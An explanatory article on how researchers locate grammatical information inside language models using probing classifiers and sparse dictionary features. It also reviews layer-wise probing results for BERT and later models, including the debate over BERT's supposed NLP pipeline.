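# Finding linguistic information in neural networks: probing classifiers and dictionary features

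## What it means to find grammar inside a network

A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict missing or upcoming words. Nobody programs rules of grammar into it. During training, an algorithm compares the network's predictions with the actual text and adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the error. These models now write with hardly any grammatical mistakes, but their fluency alone does not show whether anything inside them corresponds to what linguists call a noun, a plural or a subject.

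Researchers look for grammar inside a network in two main ways. Probing trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict a linguistic property from the numbers inside the network. Dictionary methods start without linguistic labels. They break the same numbers down into a long list of recurring patterns, and the researcher then checks whether any of them correspond to grammatical properties.

### From words to vectors

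A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens. Most are whole words, but some are fragments. Millière's *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) gives the example of GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, which splits "linguistics" into "ling", "u" and "istics". The network then looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. The list has 512 entries in Pythia-70M, a small model popular in research, and can have tens of thousands in large models.

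Nearly all modern language models are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer passes the vectors through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96), each with two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens' vectors, while the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, works on each token's vector separately. Each part adds its output to the vector instead of overwriting it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. A token's representation at a given layer is the total at that point, which is the token's original vector plus everything the earlier layers have added.

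Before the first layer, the vector for "cabinet" is the same in every sentence, apart from a code for its position. Only attention can add information from the rest of the sentence, so after some layers the vector at "cabinet" may contain information about other words. This makes the vector worth searching for grammar.

The type of model determines which parts of a sentence can affect a token's representation. BERT, which Google released in 2018 and which much of the probing literature examines, is an encoder. It is trained to fill in blanked-out words from the text on both sides, so attention runs in both directions. Today's chatbots run on generative models, also called decoders, which predict the next token and in which attention reaches only backwards. If BERT receives a complete sentence, a noun's representation may contain information copied from a verb to its right, and a probe that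 predicts the verb's form from the noun may only be detecting that copy. In a generative model, nothing to the right of a token can affect its representation. With BERT, the experimenter has to mask the verb to get a comparable test.

### The properties and a running example

Five linguistic properties come up again and again in this research.

| Property | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
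| Part of speech | the class of a word | "keys" is a noun in "the keys", a verb in "she keys in the code" |
| Dependency relation | the grammatical link between two words | in "the keys are here", "keys" is the subject of "are" |
| Grammatical number | singular or plural | "keys" is plural, "cabinet" singular |
| Semantic role | the part something plays in an event | in "the guard opened the cabinet", the guard is the one who acts |
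| Coreference | which expressions refer to the same thing | in "the guard took the keys and hid them", "them" means the keys |

The running example is the unfinished sentence "The keys to the cabinet are". Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) brought this type of sentence into language-model research in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*. The verb has to agree with its subject, "keys", even though "cabinet" is closer. Linguists call an intervening noun of the opposite number an attractor. A model that followed the rule "agree with the latest noun" would wrongly choose "is".

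Sentences with attractors are useful tests because a network can choose the right verb number in most sentences with little grammatical information. When Linzen and colleagues gave a network only the nouns of a Wikipedia sentence, in order, it chose correctly about 95% of the time. A network given all the words and trained specifically to make this choice erred in under 1% of cases overall, but in 6.5% when the subject was singular and the last noun before the verb was plural, and in 17.6% when four attractors intervened. Their networks were LSTMs, an older design that processes a sentence word by word. An LSTM trained only to predict the next word did worse than chance on the hardest cases. Millière reports that BERT, a transformer tested in 2019, made almost no errors on the same task, even with several attractors, so the open question for transformers is how they choose the right number.

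Researchers often study that question with a minimal pair, two sentences that differ only in the property of interest. "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet" end in the same noun but need different verb forms. Any difference between the network's representations at "cabinet" must come from the difference between "key" and "keys".

### Decodable, located, used

A claim to have found grammatical number in a network can mean several things, and the evidence for one may be worthless for another.

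Finding grammar inside a network can mean that a grammatical property, such as number, is decodable from the network's representations. Belinkov (2021) formalizes the set-up in *Probing Classifiers*. Let $f_l(x)$ be the representation that network $f$ produces for input $x$ at layer $l$. A probe is a second function $g$ that takes $f_l(x)$ and returns a guess $\hat{z}$, here "singular" or "plural", about the property $z$. If the guesses are accurate on sentences not used to train the probe, the property is decodable from that layer.

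The claim can also specify a layer, a token position and a direction in the vector space. In "the keys to the cabinet", the grammatical number of "keys" should be decodable at "keys" itself. It is more informative to test whether it is also decodable at "cabinet", where a generative model has to choose the verb, and from which layer onwards. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argue that such claims are testable only once they specify the model, the location, the property and the data.

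Finally, the claim can be that the network uses number, in the sense that changing the stored value would change the verb. A probe's accuracy cannot establish this because, as Belinkov points out, the researcher trains the probe after the network is finished, and the network's own task plays no part in that training. In the running example, a probe may well be able to decode at the token "cabinet" that the word is singular, yet that fact ought to have no influence on the verb. To test use, the researcher has to intervene by altering the representation while the network runs and observing the output.

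### A toy network with three numbers

Real representations are too long to write out, so imagine a network whose representations have three entries. It stores three yes-or-no properties, and each has its own arrow:

- plural: (2, 2, 1)
- noun: (−2, 1, 2)
- animal: (1, −2, 2)

The arrows are at right angles to one another and have the same length. A word's representation is the sum of the arrows for its properties.

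| Word | Properties | Representation |
|---|---|---|
| cabinet | noun | (−2, 1, 2) |
| keys | plural, noun | (0, 3, 3) |
| dog | noun, animal | (−1, −1, 4) |
| dogs | plural, noun, animal | (1, 1, 5) |

A *neuron* is a single entry of such a list, though some authors use the word only for entries inside the MLP. Neurons are easy to inspect, but here they are a poor guide because the second neuron has the value 1 for both "cabinet" and "dogs", which differ in number and in whether they refer to animals. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called *polysemantic*.

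A *direction* is a line through the space, and reading along it means taking a weighted sum of the neurons. To read "plural", multiply the three entries by 2, 2 and 1, add them up and divide by 9. The result is 1 for "keys" and "dogs" and 0 for "cabinet" and "dog". Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, write the general form as $d = \alpha a_1 + \beta a_2 + \dots + b$, where the $a_i$ are neurons. They stress that the weights are not part of the network. The weights must be learned from data, which is what a probe does, and there are infinitely many directions to choose from.

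Several directions together span a *subspace*. The plural and noun arrows, for example, span a plane. Removing everything outside that plane turns "dogs" into (0, 3, 3), which keeps its number and part of speech but loses the information that it is an animal, so it can no longer be distinguished from "keys". Properties that do not fit on one line, such as a part of speech with a dozen possible values, require a subspace.

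A *dictionary feature* is one arrow from a learned list, called the dictionary, together with its activation, which is how much of that arrow a given representation contains. With the three arrows as the dictionary, "keys" has the activations 1, 1 and 0. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns such a list from a real network. Its dictionary usually has many more arrows than the representation has entries, but only a few are active for any one token.

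### The linear representation hypothesis

The toy network stores every property as a direction by design. The linear representation hypothesis holds that real networks do something similar. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) presents a version in which each property $i$ has a direction $a_i$, and a representation is the sum $h = z_1a_1 + z_2a_2 + \dots$, where $z_i$ is how strongly the property is present. One of the paper's arguments is that a layer begins with a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can pick out a property stored as a direction in a single step.

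However, a network can store a property along one direction while a probe reads it along another. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) show this in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* with two properties, "cat" and "happy", whose storage directions are not at right angles. A probe can still read "cat" perfectly if its own direction is perpendicular to the "happy" direction, but it then differs from the direction in which the network stores "cat". Anyone who wants to edit a property has to distinguish the direction used to store it from the direction used to read it.

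There is good evidence for the linear representation hypothesis for some properties, including grammatical ones. Lee and colleagues list plurality and gender as properties that earlier work found to be linear in the final layer of Meta's LLaMA2 7B. The claim that all properties are linear has failed, since days of the week, for instance, lie on a circle in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. The weaker claim that some properties are linear is safe but nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample was not one of the properties meant. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses.

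A probe's accuracy can also depend heavily on how researchers define the property. In a network that had learned Othello, linear probes distinguished black pieces from white with only 62–75% accuracy. When the researchers labelled the pieces "mine" and "yours" instead, accuracy rose to 99%. Similarly, a failed probe for "subject" might mean that the network divides words into different categories from those in a grammar book.

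### More properties than dimensions

Three entries leave room for only three arrows at right angles. Suppose the toy network must also store whether a word has a capital letter, and uses the arrow (0, 0, 3) for this. The new arrow has to overlap with the old ones. For a token that is capitalised and nothing else, the plural reading is now 1/3 when it should be 0. A later layer could filter out an error of that size with a threshold. But reading "capitalised" from lower-case "keys" gives 1/3 from the plural arrow plus 2/3 from the noun arrow, which makes 1 when the answer should be 0. The overlap is therefore tolerable when few properties are active at once, but the errors can add up to a false reading when more are active.

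Superposition means storing more properties than there are dimensions. Elhage and colleagues produced it in small networks that had only two dimensions for five artificial properties. When the properties were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity (each property absent four times out of five), it stored four, in opposed pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes an intermediate stage in a similar model, where the directions already overlap but some properties are still not represented.

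Garg and colleagues prove that about $k^2 \log m$ dimensions are enough to store $m$ properties and read each of them linearly, if no more than $k$ are active at a time, and that this number can't be reduced much. For a fixed $k$, the number of properties can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. The number of dimensions needed grows roughly with the square of $k$. This seems to suit language, since any one sentence touches on very few of the things a text could be about.

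It is uncertain whether large language models use superposition. Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear" what carries over from their toy models. But superposition would explain why so many neurons are polysemantic, and it is the main reason for giving an SAE more directions than the representation has dimensions.

### Where the two methods came from

Researchers developed probing because they were frustrated by vectors they couldn't interpret. Belinkov traces the method to two 2015 studies that trained classifiers on word embeddings, which give each word the same vector in every sentence. In 2016 Shi, Padhi and Knight probed the internal states of a translation network to see how much syntax it had learned without being explicitly trained on it. Between 2016 and 2018 other groups did the same for sentence vectors and recurrent networks, under names such as "auxiliary prediction tasks"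 and "diagnostic classifiers". Alain and Bengio proposed linear probes for image models at about the same time. Probing was therefore already in use when BERT appeared.

Dictionary features come from sparse coding, which researchers had long used on images. Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, applied sparse coding to word embeddings. They turned vectors of 300 entries into vectors of 3,000 entries, 91% of which were zero. To test whether people could interpret the new entries, they took four words that scored high on one entry, added a word that didn't belong, and asked judges to identify it, as in "naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity". Across four kinds of embedding, the judges chose correctly 57% of the time with the original vectors and 71% with the sparse ones. Yun and colleagues applied sparse coding to transformers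 in 2021. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models, and a team at Anthropic published similar work the same year.

The people who built SAEs mostly came from a different community than those who built probes. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) describe in *Mechanistic?* how the newer group rediscovered older findings and repeated older debates. The central objection to probes also applies to SAEs. A dictionary feature that is active on every plural noun is only known to correlate with plural nouns until someone intervenes on it.

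## Training a probe on every layer and reading the result

A probe shows whether a property can be decoded from one layer. Researchers usually train one on each layer and plot accuracy against depth, hoping to see where the property becomes available. Interpreting the resulting curve is much harder than producing it.

### From labelled sentences to a curve

The experimenter starts with sentences already annotated for grammar, most of which come from collections called treebanks. The Universal Dependencies treebanks, for instance, give every word's part of speech, inflection and dependency relation under one scheme for many languages. For a narrower question, the experimenter can write the sentences. For example, to find out at which layer a probe can decode the number of "keys" (singular or plural) from the representation of "cabinet", the experimenter would generate thousands of openings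 such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet", label each with the number of its first noun, and set some aside for testing.

Next the experimenter freezes the network, so that only the probe's weights change during training. Otherwise training could rearrange the network's representations to suit the probing task, as Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) explain in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*.

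The experimenter then runs each sentence through the network once and saves the chosen word's vector from every layer. A 12-layer network yields 13 vectors per word, because layer 0, the token's vector before any attention, is included. If the tokenizer has split the word, the experimenter must choose which fragment's vector to use. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) uses the last fragment, which in a generative model is the only one whose vector can reflect the whole word. *A Matter of Framing* (Kuznetsov and Gurevych, 2020) uses the first, which is less of a problem in BERT because its attention runs in both directions.

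The probe itself can be very simple. Li and Subramani's linear probe is a ridge regression, which has an exact solution. Put the training vectors into the rows of a matrix $X$. Put the labels into a matrix $Y$ with one column per label, where a 1 marks the right label and every other entry is 0. The probe's weights are then

$$W = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top Y$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a constant that keeps the weights small, so that the probe does not fit accidents of the training data. For a new vector $x$, the probe computes $xW$ and picks the label with the highest score. Each column of $W$ is a direction, like the one for reading "plural" in the toy network. The experimenter repeats the training for each layer, and the accuracies on the test sentences make up the curve.

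Layer 0 provides the baseline for accuracy at later layers. In the cabinet experiment, accuracy at layer 0 must be 50%, because the vector for "cabinet" is the same after "key" and after "keys". Anything above 50% at a later layer comes from information that attention has carried over. A probe at "keys" could score close to 100% at layer 0, because the form of the word shows that it is plural, so a score of 95% at layer 8 would not be evidence that context had contributed anything.

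### Edge probing

Part of speech is a property of one word, but a dependency relation or a coreference link holds between two. In a separate 2019 paper, Tenney and a larger group introduced edge probing to give all such tasks the same format. The probe receives one or two spans (stretches of neighbouring tokens) and predicts a label. For example, given the spans "keys" and "are" in "The keys to the cabinet are", the probe should predict "subject". For part of speech, it needs only one span containing a single word.

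The probe receives only the vectors inside the spans. It has no access to the words in between, so any information it needs about the structure of the sentence must already be in those vectors.

Tenney and colleagues applied the method to BERT with eight tasks: parts of speech, constituents (phrases such as "to the cabinet"), dependencies, semantic roles, coreference, types of named entities, relations between two nouns, and "proto-roles", which record such things as whether a participant acts on purpose. They scored each task by F1, which balances the share of the probe's labels that are right against the share of the correct labels that it finds.

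### Mixing weights and cumulative scores

Probing one layer at a time can give misleading results if information about a word is spread across several layers, or if the network discards some of it in higher layers. Tenney and colleagues therefore let their probes combine layers, and derived two measures of depth.

Scalar mixing gives the probe a weighted sum of all layers. For token $i$ and task $\tau$, the input is

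$$h_{i,\tau} = \gamma_\tau \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s_\tau^{(\ell)} h_i^{(\ell)}, \qquad s_\tau = \mathrm{softmax}(a_\tau)$$

Here $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the token's representation at layer $\ell$, $a_\tau$ contains one learned number per layer, and $\gamma_\tau$ is a learned overall scale. The softmax function turns the numbers in $a_\tau$ into positive weights that add up to 1. The probe learns these weights along with its own, and Tenney and colleagues take a large weight as a sign that the layer contains more information for the task. The centre of gravity summarises the weights as an average layer:

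$$\bar{E}_s[\ell] = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \ell \cdot s_\tau^{(\ell)}$$

Weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3 on layers 0 to 3 would give 0.2 + 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.9.

Cumulative scoring measures how many layers a correct answer requires. The first probe, $P^{(0)}$, receives layer 0 only, the next receives layers 0 and 1, and so on to the top. The gain from adding layer $\ell$ is

$$\Delta^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{Score}(P^{(\ell)}) - \mathrm{Score}(P^{(\ell-1)})$$

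and the expected layer is the average of the layer numbers, weighted by these gains:

$$\bar{E}_\Delta[\ell] = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell \cdot \Delta^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta^{(\ell)}}$$

Suppose the probes reach accuracies of 0.80, 0.86, 0.90 and 0.91 at layers 0 to 3. The gains are 0.06, 0.04 and 0.01, which add up to 0.11. The expected layer is (1 × 0.06 + 2 × 0.04 + 3 × 0.01) / 0.11 = 0.17 / 0.11, or about 1.5. The formula ignores the 80% of test cases that the probe gets right at layer 0, without context, and the 9% that it still gets wrong at layer 3, so 1.5 describes only the remaining 11%.

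### The pipeline claim of 2019

Language software used to run a series of programs that tagged parts of speech, parsed the sentence, and then looked for names, semantic roles and coreference. Tenney and colleagues reported that the 24-layer BERT-large reproduces this order across its layers, with parts of speech first, followed by constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. Syntactic information was concentrated in a few layers, while semantic information was generally more diffuse. For noun relations and proto-roles, the mixing weights were almost uniform across layers. The 12-layer BERT-base showed the same order at roughly the same relative depths.

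However, a probe on layer 0 in the same paper already got 89% of part-of-speech tags right, so the depth assigned to parts of speech depends on the minority of words that need context. The same tasks also appear at very different depths under the two measures, with the largest gains mostly in layers 1 to 7 and the largest mixing weights in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to shortcuts, because many cases are easy to guess from shallow statistics and only the hard ones need more layers.

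Individual sentences did not always follow the order either. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes on lower layers labelled "toronto" as a place. The label changed to an organisation, meaning the sports team, only after the probes had identified the word's semantic role as the thing being smoked.

Ganesh Jawahar, Benoît Sagot and Djamé Seddah published *What Does BERT Learn about the Structure of Language?* in the same year. They probed each layer of BERT-base with ten tasks that require one label for a whole sentence. They concluded that surface information is at the bottom of the network, syntactic information in the middle and semantic information at the top. Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) list the best layer for each task in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*

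| Group | What the probe predicts | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | length of the sentence | 3 |
| Surface | which target word the sentence contains | 4 |
| Syntactic | depth of the syntax tree | 6 |
| Syntactic | sequence of the topmost phrases | 7 |
| Syntactic | whether two neighbouring words have changed places | 9 |
| Semantic | number of the subject | 6 |
| Semantic | number of the object | 7 |
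| Semantic | tense | 9 |
| Semantic | whether two joined clauses have changed places | 9 |
| Semantic | whether another word has replaced a noun or verb | 12 |

### Does the order hold up?

The table does not fit the conclusion very well. All the syntactic tasks and four of the five semantic ones peak between layers 6 and 9. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a survey of research on BERT, called the conclusion "surprising" for this reason. Niu and colleagues tested it with Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between two rankings that is 1 when they match and near 0 when they are unrelated. The τ between the best layers and the supposed order was 0.60, but it dropped to 0.27 without the surface tasks, the only ones that stood clearly apart.

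The grouping is also debatable, because number and tense are arguably matters of grammar, as Niu and colleagues concede. Moving them to the syntactic group would leave two semantic tasks, whose best layers are 9 and 12. That fits the pipeline better, but two tasks are very little evidence. The margins are also small. On the tense task, accuracy at layers 6 and 11 differs by only 0.3 percentage points, so the best layer could easily change if someone repeated the training.

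Niu and colleagues found that, across the eight edge-probing tasks, the pipeline order correlates very strongly with the expected layer (r = 0.93) but only weakly with the centre of gravity (r = 0.32, which could well be chance with eight tasks). They also object to the expected layer as a measure, because a task with equal gains at layers 1 and 23 would have an expected layer of 12, even though layer 12 added no gain. This matters because the gains on the most semantic tasks extend over nearly the whole network. Tasks later in the pipeline have more evenly spread gains, and an even spread by itself pushes the average towards the middle layers. Every task had its largest single gain within the first four layers, and six of the eight had it in the first layer.

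Niu and colleagues conclude that the data fit equally well with an account in which surface, syntactic and semantic information run in parallel through all the layers, which leaves the pipeline possible but unproven.

Niu and colleagues' own probe, GridLoc, learns separate layer weights for every sentence. Within each layer, a small recurrent network assigns weights to the tokens, and the probe adds up the weighted token vectors. A second set of weights combines the layers, and a classifier predicts the label from the result. Niu and colleagues trained GridLoc on the ten sentence-level tasks with 20 random seeds (the numbers that determine a probe's starting weights) and recorded 30 rounds of training for each.

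The layer with the highest weight varied from sentence to sentence, with a standard deviation of 0.6 layers for tree depth and 2.4 for tense. The standard deviation also depended on the seed. On the task with swapped neighbouring words, it was 2.16 layers with one seed and 0.78 with another. Over all runs, τ was 0.50 with the surface tasks included and 0.13 without them.

The token weights were much steadier. For subject number, GridLoc put its weight on the subject noun, or on the fragment with the plural ending, in almost every layer. The exception was tree depth, for which the probe put its weight on prepositions at layer 3.2 on average and on nouns at layer 7.3. So words that a pipeline would process at the same stage mattered at different layers.

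### Learned weights and vector length

Scalar mixing and GridLoc both treat a learned weight as a sign of importance. *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2021) shows that a large weight may merely compensate for short vectors. If the vectors at layer 0 are a tenth as long as those at other layers, they need ten times the weight to make the same contribution. In XLNet, a 2019 model related to BERT, the vectors at layer 0 are far shorter than the rest. An earlier study had concluded from the weights that XLNet relies heavily on that layer for coreference. BERT's vectors vary less in length, so the results for BERT are less prone to this error.

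Fayyaz and colleagues probed each layer separately and scored it by how much a probe could compress the labels. Linguistic information was concentrated in earlier layers in XLNet than in BERT, and in later layers in ELECTRA. They suspect that the training tasks explain the difference. BERT has to recover the original words at the top of the network, which may displace more abstract information, while ELECTRA has to detect words that another network has replaced. The best layer in one model may therefore not be the best in a model trained on a different task.

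### Different depths within one property

An average over all words can hide differences between them. De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, probed a Dutch BERT and a multilingual one, and found roughly the order that Tenney and colleagues had reported for English. In part-of-speech tagging, the probes on all 13 layers of both models gave the right tag for the same 85% of the test words, so the paper concentrates on the remaining 1,720.

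Among these hard cases, accuracy on small, fixed classes of words such as determiners and pronouns rose until about layer 6 and then stayed level. Nouns became decodable early, while accuracy on verbs kept improving for longer. Adjectives and adverbs became harder to tell apart in the later layers. The predicted class of a single token can also switch back and forth between layers. In one sentence, the probes on the Dutch model mistook the conjunction "maar" ("but") for an adverb at layers 4, 5 and 10, but not at layers 6 to 9.

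Total accuracy can stay the same from one layer to the next even when the probes make different mistakes. De Vries and colleagues therefore advise people who use BERT's representations in another program to combine several layers instead of picking the best one.

### Different labels, different layers

The result also depends on which scheme the experimenter uses to label semantic roles. Linguists disagree about how many of these roles there are and how to define them. In "Mary bought a book", PropBank labels Mary with the generic "Arg0". VerbNet uses "Agent", one of about 30 roles shared by all verbs, and FrameNet uses "Buyer", a role specific to commercial situations. Kuznetsov and Gurevych used English sentences labelled under all three schemes, with 5, 23 and 189 roles respectively. They trained edge probes on multilingual BERT with separate mixing weights for the verb and the participant.

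For the participant, the largest weights fell on much the same layers as in a probe for dependency relations, under all three labelling schemes. For the verb, this was true only with PropBank labels. With VerbNet and FrameNet labels, the weights shifted towards the lower layers, where the identity of the word is easiest to read. VerbNet and FrameNet define their roles for groups of verbs, so recognising the verb helps the probe. Vector length cannot explain this difference, because all three schemes used the same vectors.

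German PropBank labels behaved like FrameNet labels. They have the same names as the English PropBank labels, but other researchers had derived them from a corpus with FrameNet annotation. *How is BERT surprised?* (2021) mentions that the labelling scheme has a similar effect for syntax.

### What a deep layer adds to layer 0

Deep layers may add information even when probe accuracy falls or stays flat from layer to layer. Suppose probes on layer 0 and layer 10 both tag 89% of words correctly. Layer 10 may have gained information about each word's context but lost information about the word itself, so that the two effects on accuracy cancel out.

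Conditional probing measures what a deeper layer adds to the information already in layer 0. The experimenter trains one probe on the layer-0 vector $b$ and another on both $b$ and the deeper vector $h$, here taken from layer 10. If the first probe reaches 89% accuracy and the second reaches 96%, layer 10 adds seven points. The formal version uses uncertainty instead of accuracy. $U(b)$ is the uncertainty about the labels that remains when the best probe of a given type is given only $b$, and $U(b, h)$ is the uncertainty that remains when it is given both vectors. The deeper layer adds $U(b) - U(b, h)$. Cumulative scoring is similar but gives the probe all the lower layers, so a deep layer's score includes only information that none of them supplied.

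*Conditional probing* (2021) applied this method to ELMo and RoBERTa, two other language models, and found usable part-of-speech information in much deeper layers than earlier comparisons had suggested. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) proposes adding a ceiling, the best score that any predictor could achieve from the full input. A score of 0.6 is nearly as high as possible if the ceiling is 0.65, but not if it is 1.

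### The evidence as of 2026

Syntax is most often found to be easiest to decode in the middle layers. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformers that had appeared by July 2025. Fifty-six of the probing studies reported where probing worked best, most often the middle layers. One well-known example is the structural probe, which reconstructs syntax trees and did best at layers 6 to 9 of BERT-base. However, the studies typically describe syntax as weaker in the other layers, not absent, and they differ on where the middle layers end and the upper layers begin.

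The consensus also rests on a narrow range of models and languages, despite the number of articles. BERT accounts for 30% of the results in the review, or 58% with its variants, and 69% of the articles study only English. Of 147 studies that used probes, 85% recovered syntactic information, but Graichen and colleagues think this share may be high partly because positive results are easier to publish.

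Another method gives some support to the idea that semantic information is more diffuse than syntactic information. *Bird's Eye* (2021) estimated how much information BERT's representations share with whole syntactic and semantic graphs. The estimate for syntax fell in the upper layers, while the estimate for semantics was lower but steady throughout the network.

Gerald Penn, who co-wrote the 2022 critique of the pipeline, has since found evidence of syntax in early layers without using a probe. Liu, Srinivasan and Penn (2026) compared the directions and lengths of token vectors in *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets*. They call a token a repelling magnet if the vectors that point in a similar direction tend to be short, and an attracting magnet if they tend to be long. In the early layers of five models, including BERT, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, the repelling magnets were mostly function words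 such as "the" and "was".

Liu and colleagues zeroed the strong repelling magnets at layer 1 in BERT models fine-tuned for particular tasks. Part-of-speech tagging accuracy fell to 7%, compared with 74% when they zeroed the same number of random tokens. Sentiment classification accuracy was 61%, compared with 78% for random tokens. Zeroing the strong attracting magnets at layer 12 affected sentiment more than tagging. Sentiment accuracy was 70%, compared with 90% for random tokens, while tagging accuracy differed by less than three points. These results support the view that BERT handles syntax in early layers and semantics in late ones, although the intervention tested only one syntactic task. The evidence for the other models is so far only correlational.

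### Inflection and word identity in newer models

Li and Subramani probed 25 models, from BERT-base to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, in six languages. At each layer they trained probes to predict a word's inflection, such as plural or past tense, and its lexeme, the dictionary word it is a form of ("walk" for "walked").

No layer is clearly best for identifying inflection. In English, a linear probe identified it with about 0.9 to 1.0 accuracy at every depth. Only Turkish was somewhat lower, at 0.8 to 0.9. Accuracy for lexemes started at 0.8 to 1.0 in English and fell with depth, most steeply in BERT and its relatives. In Turkish it dropped from 0.95 to 0.25. Li and Subramani suggest that models retain inflection because it constrains the form of the text, and lose word identity as the representations come to reflect context. They add that the lexeme task may be harder because it has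 far more labels, many of them rare.

They also repeated the training with a random label for each word form, a check known as a control task. Accuracy on inflection was 0.4 to 0.6 higher with the real labels than with random ones. Accuracy on lexemes hardly differed, so high lexeme accuracy in the early layers may reflect little more than the probe's ability to recognise individual word forms.

The flat curve for inflection is less informative than it may seem, because a word's form often reveals its inflection. Li and Subramani probed each word at its own position. Their results show that the number of "keys" remains decodable at "keys" through every layer, but they don't show at which layer it becomes decodable at "cabinet".

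They extended the study in several directions:

- **Parts of a layer.** Probes on the output of the attention part were less accurate than probes on the residual stream. For lexemes in the middle layers, accuracy was roughly 0.2 to 0.4 as against 0.6 to 0.9.
- **Training.** In two models with saved intermediate versions, inflection was highly decodable from the earliest version onwards, while the representation of lexemes kept changing.
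- **Steering.** Adding the average difference between, say, "-ed" forms and "-ing" forms to a word's representation usually changed the probe's prediction. Li and Subramani did not measure the effect on the text that the model produces, so the experiment does not show that the model uses these directions.
- **Extreme values.** In the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, single entries reached about 8,000, compared with 30 to 40 in a Llama model. With such differences in scale, mixing weights are even less trustworthy than in XLNet.

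### Syntax and meaning in DeepSeek-V3

In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) studied DeepSeek-V3, a much larger generative model with 671 billion parameters. They relied on averages instead of training a probe on labels. They collected about 2,000 pairs of what they called syntax twins, sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". To study meaning, they paired each original sentence with an English paraphrase.

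To compare the originals with their partners, they checked whether the two sets have the same neighbours. Let $r^A_{ij}$ be the rank of sentence $j$ by its distance from sentence $i$ in set $A$, with rank 1 for the nearest. For two sets of $N$ sentences, the similarity is

$$1 - \frac{1}{N^2}\Big(\sum_{i,j:\,r^A_{ij}=1} r^B_{ij} + \sum_{i,j:\,r^B_{ij}=1} r^A_{ij}\Big)$$

If nearest neighbours in one set are also nearest neighbours in the other, the result is close to 1. If the sets are unrelated, the average rank is about $N/2$ and the result is about 0.

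Acevedo and colleagues represented each sentence by the concatenated vectors of its last six tokens. With this representation, the similarity between syntax twins was above 0.7 at every layer. The similarity between paraphrases was low in the early layers, high in the central ones, and clearly fell again only at the last layer. Semantics therefore peaks in the centre of the network, while syntax stays prominent over a wider range of layers. The results were broadly the same in two smaller models. The early appearance of syntax is not very surprising, since "syntax" here means a sequence of parts of speech, and most parts of speech can already be decoded at layer 0.

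Acevedo and colleagues then tried to remove each kind of information. The syntactic centroid $S_i$ of a sentence is the average of the vectors of other sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech. Their meanings differ, so averaging should cancel the meanings out and leave the shared structure. The semantic centroid is the average over translations into six languages. To remove the syntactic centroid from a sentence vector $X_i$, they subtracted the part of $X_i$ that lies along it:

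$$X_i - \frac{X_i \cdot S_i}{|S_i|^2} S_i$$

The same operation works in the toy network. Subtracting the plural arrow (2, 2, 1) from "dogs" (1, 1, 5) gives (−1, −1, 4), the vector for "dog".

Two tests measured the effect. The first checked whether a linear probe could identify the sequence of parts of speech, and the second checked whether a search returned the right paraphrase among the three most similar vectors. The table gives the success rate for each test at the best layer.

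| Removed from the sentence vector | Part-of-speech sequence | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| its semantic centroid | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| its syntactic centroid | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| the semantic centroid of another sentence | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| the syntactic centroid of another sentence | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Information about syntax and meaning is partly separable, and much of each is linear. It is less clear how far meaning depends on syntax. Removing the syntactic centroid lowered the similarity between paraphrases, especially in the central layers, but in the table it made paraphrases slightly easier to find. The sentences were English and at most ten words long. Together the centroids accounted for at most about 40% of the squared length of the vectors in the central layers, so most of what the vectors contain remains unexplained.

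### Using a best layer

The best layer is the one where one type of probe most accurately predicts one set of labels in one model. Knowing it helps researchers decide where to look for a direction or try an intervention first. If its accuracy exceeds that of neighbouring layers by less than the variation between random seeds, reporting a range of layers is more honest.

The peak in accuracy does not show where the network computes the property. Every layer adds to the residual stream, so information written at layer 5 can still be there at layer 20. In the cabinet experiment, the first layer where accuracy exceeds 50% is more informative than the peak, because attention must have brought the grammatical number of "keys" to "cabinet" by then. Accuracy may keep rising just because later layers make the information easier for the probe to read.

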